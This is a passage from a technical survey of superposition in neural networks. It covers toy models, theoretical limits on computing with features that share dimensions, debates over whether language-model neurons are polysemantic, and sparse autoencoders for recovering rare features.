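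With small datasets, the trained models with two hidden dimensions did arrange the examples around a circle, as in the construction described earlier, and their feature directions looked disordered. With large datasets, five features formed a pentagon and the network largely did not represent the other 9,995. At intermediate sizes, adding data first raised the loss on new inputs and then lowered it, a pattern called double descent.

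In comments published with the paper, Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn each reproduced the main pattern. Jermyn's models needed about 20,000 examples to start storing general features, compared with about 5,000 in the original, and neither side could explain the difference.

Jermyn also found that changing the firing probability moved this point, but changing the weight decay did not. Models began to store general features once the training set contained each feature roughly ten times. That means about 10,000 examples for a feature with a firing probability of 0.001, and it would mean ten million for a feature with a probability of one in a million. The pattern was less clean in models with more hidden dimensions, so ten is only a rough guide.

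In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained the models with a range of learning rates and found that memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. As datasets grew beyond about 1,000 examples, the best memorising solutions stored clusters of examples with shared features instead of individual examples. The confusing middle regime was a failure of optimisation, and they expect such failures to be much less common in models with more dimensions. Between roughly 10,000 and 500,000 examples, the original training runs therefore stored general features only because they missed a solution with a lower training loss.

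A network can store general features and individual training examples at the same time. Jermyn trained a model on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The repeated example got its own direction and displaced one of the five general features, but an example that appeared only two or three times had no such effect. This is roughly what we would expect if the network first drops the features whose omission adds least to the loss. Each example had a squared length of 1, so ignoring the repeated one adds about 5/30,000, or 0.00017, to the loss. Ignoring a general feature adds 0.0001 on average, the same as ignoring an example that appears three times.

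## Can a network compute with features that share dimensions?

A network can compute new features from features that share dimensions, but this generally takes far more neurons than storing them. The toy model only has to return the values it receives, while a layer in a real network also has to produce new features for later layers to use. For example, a language model might combine "is written in French" and "is a legal contract" into "is a French contract". No weighted sum of the first two features equals the third, so a layer can store both perfectly without computing the combination.

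### A neuron that detects two features together

For on/off features, a single neuron can compute the combination:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The number inside the ReLU is −1 if neither feature is present, 0 if one is, and 1 if both are, so the neuron fires only when both are present. Without the bias of −1, either feature alone would make the neuron fire.

If the two features share dimensions with others, the neuron also receives some interference e, and its output becomes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1 + e). When neither feature is active, e has to exceed 1 to cause a false output. When only one is active, the sum is already at the threshold, so any positive interference causes a false output. The neuron is meant to detect both features together, but if each is active with probability 0.01, that happens on only 0.01% of inputs, while exactly one is active on about 2%. If interference is positive half the time,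 false outputs outnumber true ones by about a hundred to one, although most of the false ones are small.

A higher threshold helps prevent false firing. The neuron 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 + e) gives the same outputs when there is no interference, and it fires falsely on a single feature only if e exceeds 0.5. But it doubles the interference when both features are present.

Sharing the neuron itself causes a different error. The neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) outputs 1 when any two of its three features are active, so its output can't show which two. To identify the pair, a network that shares neurons in this way has to compare the outputs of several neurons that have different sets of inputs.

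### The absolute-value experiment

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network would learn to share neurons between computations. Their network had to output the absolute value of each input feature, with active values spread evenly between −1 and 1. Two neurons can do this exactly for one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution.

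They then trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to compute the absolute value of 20 features exactly. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before, so the twentieth counted about a seventieth as much as the first. When features were common, each neuron responded to one feature. When they were rare enough, neurons responded to several, and the network approximated the absolute value of more features than it could have computed with separate neurons. Between these extremes, neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic, while many others had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for one or more secondary features.

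Elhage and colleagues traced how one lightly shared network limited the damage. It stored one feature strongly and another weakly in the same neuron, then reversed the sizes in the output weights. With their example weights, the neuron computes

h = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂)

and sends h/2 to output 1 and 2h to output 2. If only feature 2 is active, with value −1, then h is 0.5. Output 2 correctly receives 1, and output 1 receives a false signal of only 0.25. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, then h is 2. Output 1 correctly receives 1, but output 2 receives a false signal of 4.

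Nearly all the interference therefore goes from feature 1 to output 2, and a second neuron cancels it. This neuron fires when feature 1 is positive and subtracts a large amount from output 2. The total becomes zero or negative, so the ReLU on the output returns zero. The subtraction can also remove a true signal for feature 2, but only when both features are active.

The experiment shows that training can find shared computations, but it does not show how much they help. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the losses of networks trained on rarer and more common features are not comparable, because the tasks differ. Each feature also had its own input and output, so the features shared only the hidden neurons.

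### Computing every pair at once

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied the harder task of computing the AND of every pair among n on/off features. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features need 499,500 neurons.

Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random set of features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two of its features are present. The network reads a particular pair by averaging all the neurons connected to both features.

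Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each feature connects to a random 5% of them. Features 1 and 2 then share about 25 neurons, and the average activation of those neurons is the readout for the pair. When both features are present, all 25 neurons fire and the readout is at least 1. If feature 1 is present with feature 3 instead, only the roughly 5% of the 25 that also connect to feature 3 fire, so the readout is about 0.05 instead of 0. If two features other than 1 and 2 are present, only about 0.25% of the 25 fire. A wider layer makes these errors smaller because it can use sparser connections and still have enough neurons for every pair.

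The theorem guarantees an error below ε for every pair and every input with at most k active features, where k stays fixed as n grows. If each feature has its own input, the required width grows only as a power of log n, divided by ε². The result is of limited practical use because that power is the eighth, as Shi and colleagues note. For a million features, that comes to about 25 billion neurons before any constant factor.

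If the inputs already share dimensions, the layer has to estimate each feature before combining them, and the estimates contain interference. Hänni and colleagues proved that a width of about √n/ε² is enough in this case, ignoring powers of log n.

A feature also has to be readable with some margin. Suppose one feature is "the first number is positive" and another is "the second number is positive", where both numbers can be arbitrarily close to zero. A threshold can read each feature perfectly, but Hänni and colleagues showed that no single ReLU layer can make the AND of the two readable by a threshold on every input, because the layer's output can't change fast enough near the boundary.

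Errors also build up when a network computes many steps in a row. To prevent this, Hänni and colleagues alternate the computing layers with layers that push each feature's estimate back towards 0 or 1. They argue that a network of width about n^(2/3)k² can then carry out a computation with n features at each step, at most k of them active. The number of steps can be any fixed power of n, and the result is correct on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Part of the proof is still a draft.

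#### Random weights compute ANDs too

A layer may contain these ANDs even without training. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights and no biases almost always contains every pairwise AND in readable form.

The AND of two features can be read by adding the outputs of neurons on which the features' weights have the same sign and subtracting the outputs of those on which the signs differ. If only one feature is active, the two groups have the same average output and cancel. If both are active, same-sign weights reinforce each other. With weights drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, the average output is then about 0.80 in the same-sign group and 0.33 in the other. Because this works with random weights, being able to read an AND from a layer doesn't show that training put it there or that the network uses it.

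### How many features can a layer compute?

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses a counting argument to give an upper limit on how much a network can compute with features that share dimensions. It considers networks that compute a chosen list of N pairwise ANDs. The same architecture must handle any such list, so the weights have to specify which pair each output corresponds to.

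N outputs can appear in N! different orders, and each order needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(N!) bits, which is roughly N log₂ N. For a million ANDs, this is about 18.5 million bits. If the network has one m × m table of weights with 8 bits each, the width m must be at least about 1,500.

In general, a network with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight needs a width of at least order √(N log N) to compute N features. A layer of width m can therefore compute at most about m²/log m features, so doubling the width only about quadruples the limit. The number of features the layer can store grows much faster, exponentially with m, when only a few are active at once.

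The limit holds even if no input has more than two active features. It also holds if the network gets a fixed fraction of the test inputs wrong, as long as that fraction is below half. Each test input makes exactly one AND true. The proven limit is slightly weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter.

Adler and Shavit also built networks that come close to the limit. For inputs with at most two active features, their construction computes any list of N ANDs without error, using about √N log N neurons and a fixed number of layers. It assigns a random set of neurons to each AND and sends both its input features to that set, where a bias of −1 is used to test whether both are present. Averaging over the set and applying further thresholds then removes the interference. This works if each feature appears in few ANDs, but features that appear in many need a different arrangement. Shi and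 colleagues report that Adler, Shavit and a colleague later found signs of the same routing in small trained networks.

With k active features, the width grows by a further factor of about k2^k log n. When k is 10, k2^k alone is 10,240, so the construction is practical only when very few features are active.

| Result | What the layer or network does | Active features | Error | Width, ignoring constants |
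|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Stores n features | Fixed number | Small, on every readout | log n |
| Hänni and colleagues, separate inputs | Computes all pairs of n features | Fixed number | Below ε on every input | Power of log n, divided by ε² |
| Hänni and colleagues, shared inputs | Computes all pairs of n features | Fixed number | Below ε on every input | √n/ε², times a power of log n |
| Hänni and colleagues, many steps | Computes n features at each step | At most k at each step | Small, on nearly all inputs | n^(2/3)k², times a power of log n |
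| Adler and Shavit, construction | Computes any list of N pairs | At most two | None | √N log N |
| Adler and Shavit, lower limit | Computes any list of N pairs | Two | Wrong on less than half of test inputs | At least √(N log N) |

Hänni and colleagues' result is consistent with Adler and Shavit's limit, even though n features have about n²/2 pairs and a width of about √n is far below the square root of that number. Computing all pairs is one fixed task, so the layer's weights don't have to specify a list of pairs. The readout selects a particular pair, and its weights don't count towards the width.

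### The dispute over compressed computation

These constructions show that suitable weights exist. Training seemed to find such weights in a small network described in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025). The network had only 50 ReLU neurons and was trained to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 rare features with values between −1 and 1. A direct connection carried the inputs past the neurons to the output, so the neurons apparently had to compute only the 100 ReLUs.

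The obvious solution gives 50 features one neuron each and ignores the other 50. Ignoring a feature gives an average squared error of 1/6 when that feature is active, so the average over all 100 features is 0.0833. The trained network's error was about 0.06, and it treated all 100 features alike. Braun and colleagues suspected that the network's solution depended less on features being rarely active than superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation".

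Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the direct connection. It passed the 100 inputs through random directions in 1,000 dimensions, which are only nearly perpendicular. Each output therefore received a little of every other input, and the neurons had to correct this as well. Their real target was

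ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a table of small numbers that mixes the inputs.

When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing by setting M to zero, the network's loss on rare features no longer fell below 0.0833. As they increased the mixing from zero, the loss fell at first and later rose again. When they trained a network with mixing and then continued its training without it, the loss immediately returned to that of the obvious solution, which suggests that the mixing had not merely helped training find a good solution.

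The extra job probably lowers the loss because mixing makes some combinations of outputs larger and others smaller, so 50 neurons can handle the large ones and ignore the rest without adding much to the loss. Consistent with this, the neurons' weights lay mostly along the 50 directions that the mixing made largest. However, Bhagat and colleagues did not fully work out the mechanism. Weights they built from M alone did better than the obvious solution but worse than the trained network.

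#### Why squared error does not reward sharing here

Without mixing, no weights can bring the error below 0.0833 when one feature is active at a time. The neurons have no biases, so the output for a positive input x is x times a fixed list of 100 numbers, as with a linear readout. The earlier limit for linear readouts therefore applies, so with 50 dimensions the error can't be lower than the error from ignoring 50 of the 100 features.

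This limit does not apply to the absolute-value network, whose output had a bias and a ReLU to remove interference. So the 50-neuron network's failure under squared error does not show that squared error always prevents a network from computing with features that share dimensions.

#### A different loss gives a different answer

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the direct connection and changed the loss. With squared error, their network learned only half of the 100 features. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all of them about equally well. The other exponents above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly across features.

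Raising errors to a higher power gives more weight to a few large errors than to many small ones. One error of 1 and ten errors of 0.316 have the same total squared error, but the fourth powers of the ten small errors add up to only a tenth of the large error's. With this measure, ignoring half the features gave a loss about 28 times that of the trained solution.

The solution resembles the random connections of Hänni and colleagues. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 such sets. To test whether these sets identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the strongest output switched to the other feature. Replacing the trained weights with a hand-designed code and three adjustable numbers raised the loss by only about 12%.

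However, the network's outputs are too small, at about 0.81 times the correct value. With outputs of that size and only 50 dimensions, its squared error must be at least 38% higher than the obvious solution's when one positive feature is active. Most of this error consists of false signals on the other 99 outputs, which can be as small as about 0.08 each for a full-strength input. A later layer with a threshold could remove signals of that size, but it could not recover the 50 features that the obvious solution ignores.

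Borobia and colleagues found the same effect of the loss in 400 small networks of different widths. After training with squared error, at least one feature could not be read reliably with a weighted sum and a threshold, even when it was the only active one. After training with the fourth power of the error, every feature stayed readable with up to four active features in the narrowest networks and up to ten in the widest, which had 400 neurons. Training's advantage over a random arrangement shrank from 42% to 18% as the networks got wider.

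The two sides of the dispute now largely agree. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers on the 50-neuron network. The original network got its low loss from mixing, but a similar network shares neurons to compute all 100 functions when the loss penalises large errors heavily enough. It is still unclear whether the losses used to train language models have this effect, or whether such solutions persist in networks with several layers.

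## Do large trained networks store rare features this way?

Large language models probably store more features in the vector that carries information between their layers than that vector has dimensions. It is much less clear whether their individual neurons also serve unrelated rare features, and several studies from late 2026 suggest that this happens less than researchers used to think. Most of the evidence on both sides is averaged over many features, so rare features barely affect it.

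In a transformer, each token has a vector called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds its results to. Many of these results come from an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons usually several times wider than the residual stream. The superposition account could hold for the residual stream but not for the MLP neurons.

### What would count as evidence

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features. To show superposition in a layer of width m, researchers would have to find more than m distinct features, recover each one from the layer's activations, and show that the rest of the network uses them. They should also be able to recover a feature when it appears without the features that usually occur with it. Otherwise, a decoder may only be predicting it from those other features, as happened with "Beatles" in the Wikipedia models.

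Polysemantic neurons are far from enough to show that a network uses superposition. They can also arise by chance, from feature directions that are rotated relative to the neurons, or from noise that pushes a network to store the same feature in several places. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that dictionary methods, which search for sparse feature directions, can also find interpretable features where there is no superposition.

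Finding a direction that controls a model's behaviour is not enough either, because a vector can have a reliable effect without representing a feature. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a vector that, when added to a language model's activations, steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards one task but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated one. If these were feature directions in the sense used so far, changing a vector's strength would change only how strongly one feature is present, and adding the two vectors would produce both features. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the results don't show that a model's own features do.

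### Token directions and the width of the model

The last step of a language model compares the residual stream with one direction for each token in its vocabulary. A vocabulary can contain more than 50,000 tokens, but the residual stream has at most a few thousand dimensions, so these directions have to overlap. Liu and colleagues studied how this overlap affects the loss as models get wider.

They began with toy models of 10,240 features whose frequencies fell with rank exponentially, linearly, or as a power law with exponent 1.2. They again used weight decay to control whether a model kept only the most frequent features or all of them.

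When a model keeps only the m most frequent features, the dropped ones account for nearly all its loss. If frequencies follow a power law with an exponent a above 1, this loss is roughly proportional to

m^(−(a − 1))

At a = 1.2, making a model ten times as wide lowers its loss by only about 37%. With the other two frequency distributions, the loss didn't follow a power law.

When a model keeps all the features, most of the loss comes from interference. Squared overlaps average about 1/m, so the loss is roughly proportional to 1/m, and a model ten times as wide has a loss about 90% lower. Liu and colleagues found this for all three distributions, except that the loss fell faster than 1/m when frequencies were very unequal.

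They then examined four families of open language models and concluded that these models were in the second regime, where overlapping directions represent all tokens. They also concluded that the part of the loss that depends on width fell roughly as 1/m. They found similar agreement with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to the losses of language models of many sizes.

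The overlap is expected, because the designers chose a vocabulary far larger than the width. The size of the rare tokens' vectors is more informative, because training left them substantial when it could have shrunk them to nearly zero. But a model must be able to output these tokens, so they are weak evidence about whether it also stores rare properties of the input that nobody designed it to track, such as a mention of an obscure person.

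The 1/m law is also weaker evidence than it looks. Random directions also have squared overlaps of about 1/m, so overlaps of this size don't show that training arranged the directions. Wider language models usually also have more layers and many more weights, which could themselves lower the loss. A toy model without superposition also has a loss proportional to 1/m if a = 2. The argument for superposition is that it predicts 1/m for many frequency distributions, while the model without superposition predicts it only for a particular one.

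Some overlaps may be useful rather than a side effect of limited space. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that older theories of distributed representation expected related concepts to have overlapping directions, because the overlap carries meaning. It reports evidence for this in a small set of features that had human ratings. Prieto and colleagues similarly found that interference between correlated features can strengthen the signal. An average over all pairs mixes these useful overlaps with overlaps between unrelated features.

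### Students with too little room

If a network holds more features than a narrower network can, a narrower copy should lose some of them. Sarkar and Deka (2026) tested this in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* using distillation, which trains a student network to match the output probabilities of a larger teacher.

Their teacher was Pythia-410M, an open language model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024. To estimate how many features it had, they trained sparse autoencoders with 32,768 latents on three of its layers. In layer 12, 28,665 latents fired often enough to count, and an average of 218 fired on each token, so the average firing probability p was about 0.0076. They assumed that a layer of width m can hold

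m / (p log(1/p))

features, or about 27 per dimension. Guo and colleagues derived the same expression for the best number of features to keep in the toy model. By this formula, the teacher would need a width of about 1,065 to hold all its features, slightly more than it has.

Sarkar and Deka then trained five students with the same depth as the teacher but different widths. The losses below, in nats per token, measure how far each student's predictions are from the teacher's, with zero for a perfect match.

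| Width | Parameters | Features that fit, by the formula | Final loss | Excess over the widest student | Predicted loss from dropped features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 3,446 | 1.320 | 0.734 | 0.713 |
| 256 | 45 million | 6,892 | 1.008 | 0.422 | 0.359 |
| 512 | 127 million | 13,784 | 0.733 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| 768 | 247 million | 20,676 | 0.652 | 0.066 | 0.014 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 27,568 | 0.586 | 0 | 0.001 |

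The predictions in the last column follow the excess fairly well, although Sarkar and Deka fitted a scale factor of about 9 to these results to convert one kind of loss into the other. They attribute 56% of the narrowest student's loss to dropped features. But that percentage is the excess divided by the final loss, so it assumes that wider students do better only because they store more features. At width 768, the formula accounts for only about a fifth of the excess.

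The narrowest student also has less than a twentieth as many weights as the widest, so almost any theory would predict that it does worse.

Some of the loss that Sarkar and Deka call a floor may also come from unfinished learning. The widest student has the same width and depth as its teacher, so it could match the teacher perfectly by having the same weights. Its loss of 0.586 must therefore come from training, not from a lack of dimensions. Each student saw about 490 million tokens, and another 10,000 training steps still lowered the narrowest student's loss by 2.8%. Narrow students may learn more slowly.

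They also tested the formula in 48 toy-model set-ups. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the measured losses, so it ranks the students well, but it does not predict the size of their losses. The main text gives a mean absolute percentage error of 93.9%, meaning that a typical prediction missed by nearly the size of the loss itself. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract, which reports a median accuracy above 93%.

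The account's most specific prediction is that the least important features disappear first. Sarkar and Deka found that six broad properties, including whether a text was in French, contained code or was about medicine, were all still readable in the narrowest student. Accuracy at detecting French, for example, fell from 99.4% in the teacher to 98.9%. Such common properties should survive under almost any theory. They suggest that the missing features are thousands of finer ones, but leave testing individual features to later work.

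*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests this more directly by checking whether a student network represents individual neurons from its teacher. It counts a teacher neuron as represented if the student preserves at least 70% of the difference between tokens on which the neuron fires strongly and all other tokens. In a narrow student, about as many teacher neurons met this criterion without a matching student neuron as had a close copy. In one comparison, the student's neurons together predicted the activations of matched teacher neurons with a median R² of 0.858, and those of well-preserved but unmatched ones with an R² of 0.622. So the student seems to represent some teacher neurons using several of its own. But given the lower R², the student might instead hold only related neurons from which the unmatched ones can be partly inferred, and 70% is a lenient cut-off.

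### A number for superposition

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to measure superposition without knowing the true features. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer, add up each latent's activation over many inputs, and divide by the total for all latents. If qᵢ is the resulting share of latent i, the number of effective features is

F = e^H, where H = −Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ

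H is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are equal. If 500 latents have equal shares and the rest never fire, F is 500. The measure of superposition is F/m, the number of effective features per neuron. Values above 1 indicate that features share dimensions.

In toy models, this measure correlated at 0.94 with one based on the known feature directions. In small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, whose inputs are not sparse, it was 1 or less, as expected under this account. In the small language model Pythia-70M, it was highest in the early MLP layers and then declined.

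If networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs (inputs with small changes designed to cause errors) because their feature directions overlap, training against such inputs should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that it sometimes increased the number of effective features instead, especially when the task was simple and the network had ample capacity. This result counts against the idea that superposition causes adversarial vulnerability more than it counts against superposition itself.

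The measure is poor at detecting rare features because it weights each latent by how much it is used. Suppose 1,000 common latents account for 99% of all activation, divided equally, and 100,000 rare ones equally share the remaining 1%. F is then only about 1,100. In a layer with 2,000 neurons, the measure would be 0.55, indicating no superposition, even though the layer represents about 50 times as many features as it has neurons. A low value therefore doesn't rule out many rare features, though a high value is still evidence of superposition if the latents are real features, which is a separate question.

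### Looking for shared neurons in 2023

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in neurons. They trained classifiers to detect more than 100 features from a limited number of neurons, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the number of neurons to see whether one was enough to detect a feature or whether the feature was spread over several.

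The early layers seemed to represent many features, including phrases such as "social security", with small combinations of polysemantic neurons. These layers also had large input weights and negative biases, which we would expect if the model stores phrases the same way as the on/off features on a circle. In the middle layers, some broader features, such as French text, appeared to have their own neuron.

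Both findings have another possible explanation. A neuron that detects "social" followed by "security" needs a negative bias to stay inactive when only one of the words appears, even if no features share dimensions. And the fact that a classifier can identify a phrase from five neurons doesn't show that the model does so, which would require a later layer to use the same combination.

### The argument that neurons are already clean

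The best-known argument against superposition centres on the lack of any such reader. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and was one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, made the argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. After re-examining the circuit of car and dog neurons from *Zoom In*, Cammarata concluded that nothing in the network reads the supposed combination. In Cammarata's view, the connections were ordinary generalisation, and nobody has since published a second circuit with the right shape.

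The essay also describes a new version of InceptionV1, the image classifier with that circuit. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had neurons for coarser concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

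This is strong evidence against the usual explanation. If a shortage of neurons had caused the confusing mixtures, another network with the same number of neurons, trained on the same images, should have had them too.

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from audits of Qwen3-32B that the essay describes as preliminary. The positive and negative activations of each neuron were judged separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. For comparison, in a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

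Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

The essay acknowledges how much the 90% figure depends on judgment. The figure changes with what counts as one job and which activations are considered too weak to count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. One automated tool listed extra "unrelated jobs" for this neuron because it analyzed only the preceding text and did not detect that the neuron was often predicting the word "boat".

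### Testing neurons by what they do

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen blocks to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%.

They also traced which earlier neurons made a neuron fire and which later ones used its output, and grouped its uses into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. An AI agent then wrote a description of each neuron. Given the description, another model could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a removed neuron's activations with token-by-token predictions based on the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage.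 This test is harder because the predictions must have the right strength at the right tokens. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons to be genuinely polysemantic.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also supports using neurons as the unit of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons described a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders did, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a grammar task.

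In an Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judged neurons by what they add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, which it adds in proportion to its activation. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

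One of their examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shows why the two approaches can give different results. This neuron helps the model produce "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It is polysemantic when judged by its inputs but has a single function when judged by its output. The two rare facts share this neuron, but no later layer has to separate them because both lead to the same word.

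This is evidence against superposition in the neurons. If a neuron helped to represent two unrelated features for later layers, its output vector would normally contain some of both, so it would add both whenever it fired. Other neurons could cancel the unwanted part, as in the absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues, but the mixture would still be visible in each neuron's output vector. However, the method could miss a rare feature that makes up only a small part of the vector.

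Shone and Dunlap also found that many neurons usually have to change before a model gets a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons without any of them representing a mix of unrelated concepts.

### Clean neurons and a crowded residual stream

The findings about neurons conflict less with the superposition account than the papers' titles suggest, because they concern a different part of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts something like superposition in the residual stream but doubts that it occurs in MLP neurons. One reason is that if features overlapped in both places, interference would build up, and correcting it would probably use more capacity than the sharing saves. The results on computing with shared features suggest the same. Linsefors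 also notes that a method for breaking a model's weights into simpler parts yielded fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

Space is much scarcer in the residual stream, because the neurons of every layer write to it. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire that covers 23 open models, measures how many neurons a model needs on each token if its loss may rise by 2.9%. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000, or 21.5% of its neurons, which implies a total of about 1.3 million. All of the model's neurons write to a residual stream with only a few thousand dimensions.

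If most of those neurons represent distinct features, and later layers can distinguish their outputs, the residual stream must hold far more features than dimensions, so clean neurons would be an argument for superposition there. However, the 286,000 neurons active on one token cannot all carry separate graded values that later layers recover, since no decoder can recover more independent values than there are dimensions. Many of them must carry overlapping information, as Shone and Dunlap found for facts. The number of separate features is therefore well below the number of neurons, though nobody knows by how much.

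The same reply questions how far Goodfire's sparsity result extends. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the model Goodfire tested, Tigges and colleagues left untouched one block that processes every token. When that block is counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The share of neurons a model needs on a token is also not a direct measure of superposition, because a feature spread over five neurons would still use few of the model's neurons at a time.

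### Could the counts miss the rarest features?

A sample of a neuron's activations can easily miss a rare feature. Suppose a neuron responds to one main feature on one token in 1,000 and to ten unrelated features, each on one token in a million. The unrelated features then account for about 1% of the times it fires. A sample of 100 activations would contain one such case on average, and a reader could easily dismiss it as noise and conclude that the neuron represents only one feature. Tigges and colleagues themselves describe a neuron for Colorado that also responds, rarely, to tornadoes.

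The choice of texts matters for the same reason. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's results are based on, and suggests testing on random strings of words, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and malicious requests. Ordinary text contains few of these, so a description that works on ordinary text may fail on them.

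A small rise in the average loss doesn't show that a model has kept its rare features, just as a small raw loss doesn't show this in the toy model. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats per token, and removing weak activations erases a feature that occurs on one token in a million, raising the loss on that token by 5 nats. This adds only 0.000005 nats to the average. A 2.9% rise, or 0.058 nats, could therefore come from erasing more than 11,000 such features.

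None of this shows that the rare jobs exist. Examining a neuron's output vector is also less affected by the problem, because the vector stays the same however rarely a particular input occurs. The retrained InceptionV1 suggests that when neurons are scarce, a network may instead keep a coarse concept and lose the distinctions within it.

That outcome is compatible with the toy model, which merges correlated features when there is little room. If kinds of car behave like such features, we would expect a single neuron to represent many of them. The disagreement is about rare features that have nothing in common. Under the superposition account, these are the best candidates for sharing, but Cammarata argues that networks very seldom put them together.

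### What each side would have to show

To defend the claim that MLP neurons represent features in superposition, researchers would need a circuit like the one *Zoom In* seemed to have found. A combination of several neurons would have to represent a feature unrelated to their main functions, and a later neuron would have to respond to that particular combination. Altering the combination should change how the model handles that feature but leave the neurons' main functions mostly intact.

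Those who think neurons are clean would need to start from rare features instead of neurons. They could list obscure facts that a model demonstrably knows, find the neurons that matter for each fact, and check whether those neurons' other functions are related to that fact. The fact traces of Shone and Dunlap are a start, but the test would have to include facts that appear perhaps once in a million tokens or less often. The 90% figure also needs to be checked by judges who don't know which answer to expect. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of that claim.

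There is still no count of the features in the residual stream that are both separately recoverable and in use. If such features overlap, their interference should also show up in the weights. Two features that never occur together can have a strong but useless connection, because the situations in which it would do harm don't arise. Anthropic researchers had seen many unused connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and suspected this was the reason, but had no further evidence. Turner, Wu and Batson therefore trained a one-layer transformer in which they could score each connection by how much it changes the output and whether the change helps (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026). The same test in a large model would have to separate useless connections from those that matter only on inputs too rare to appear in the sample.

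## Can rare features be recovered from a trained network?

Researchers have recovered many features from language models with sparse autoencoders, but this method finds common features much more reliably than rare ones. Representing a rare feature lowers the training loss so little that an autoencoder with a limited number of latents tends to leave it out. Better training methods recovered most of the rare features in synthetic data with known features, but it is not yet clear that they do so in large language models.

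### The toy model in reverse

In the toy model, the experimenter supplies the features and training finds their directions. In a trained network, researchers can observe only the hidden state h, and have to find both the feature directions and the value of each feature on each input. A sparse autoencoder attempts this in two steps:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The first line, the encoder, takes a weighted sum of the hidden state for each latent, and the bias and ReLU set a threshold, as in the toy model's readout. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each column of D by its latent's activation, then adds the results and a constant c. The columns of D are the dictionary, a list of vectors of length 1 that serve as guesses at the feature directions.

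A dictionary usually has many more latents than the layer has dimensions, so training needs a reason to use only a few at a time. The original method minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

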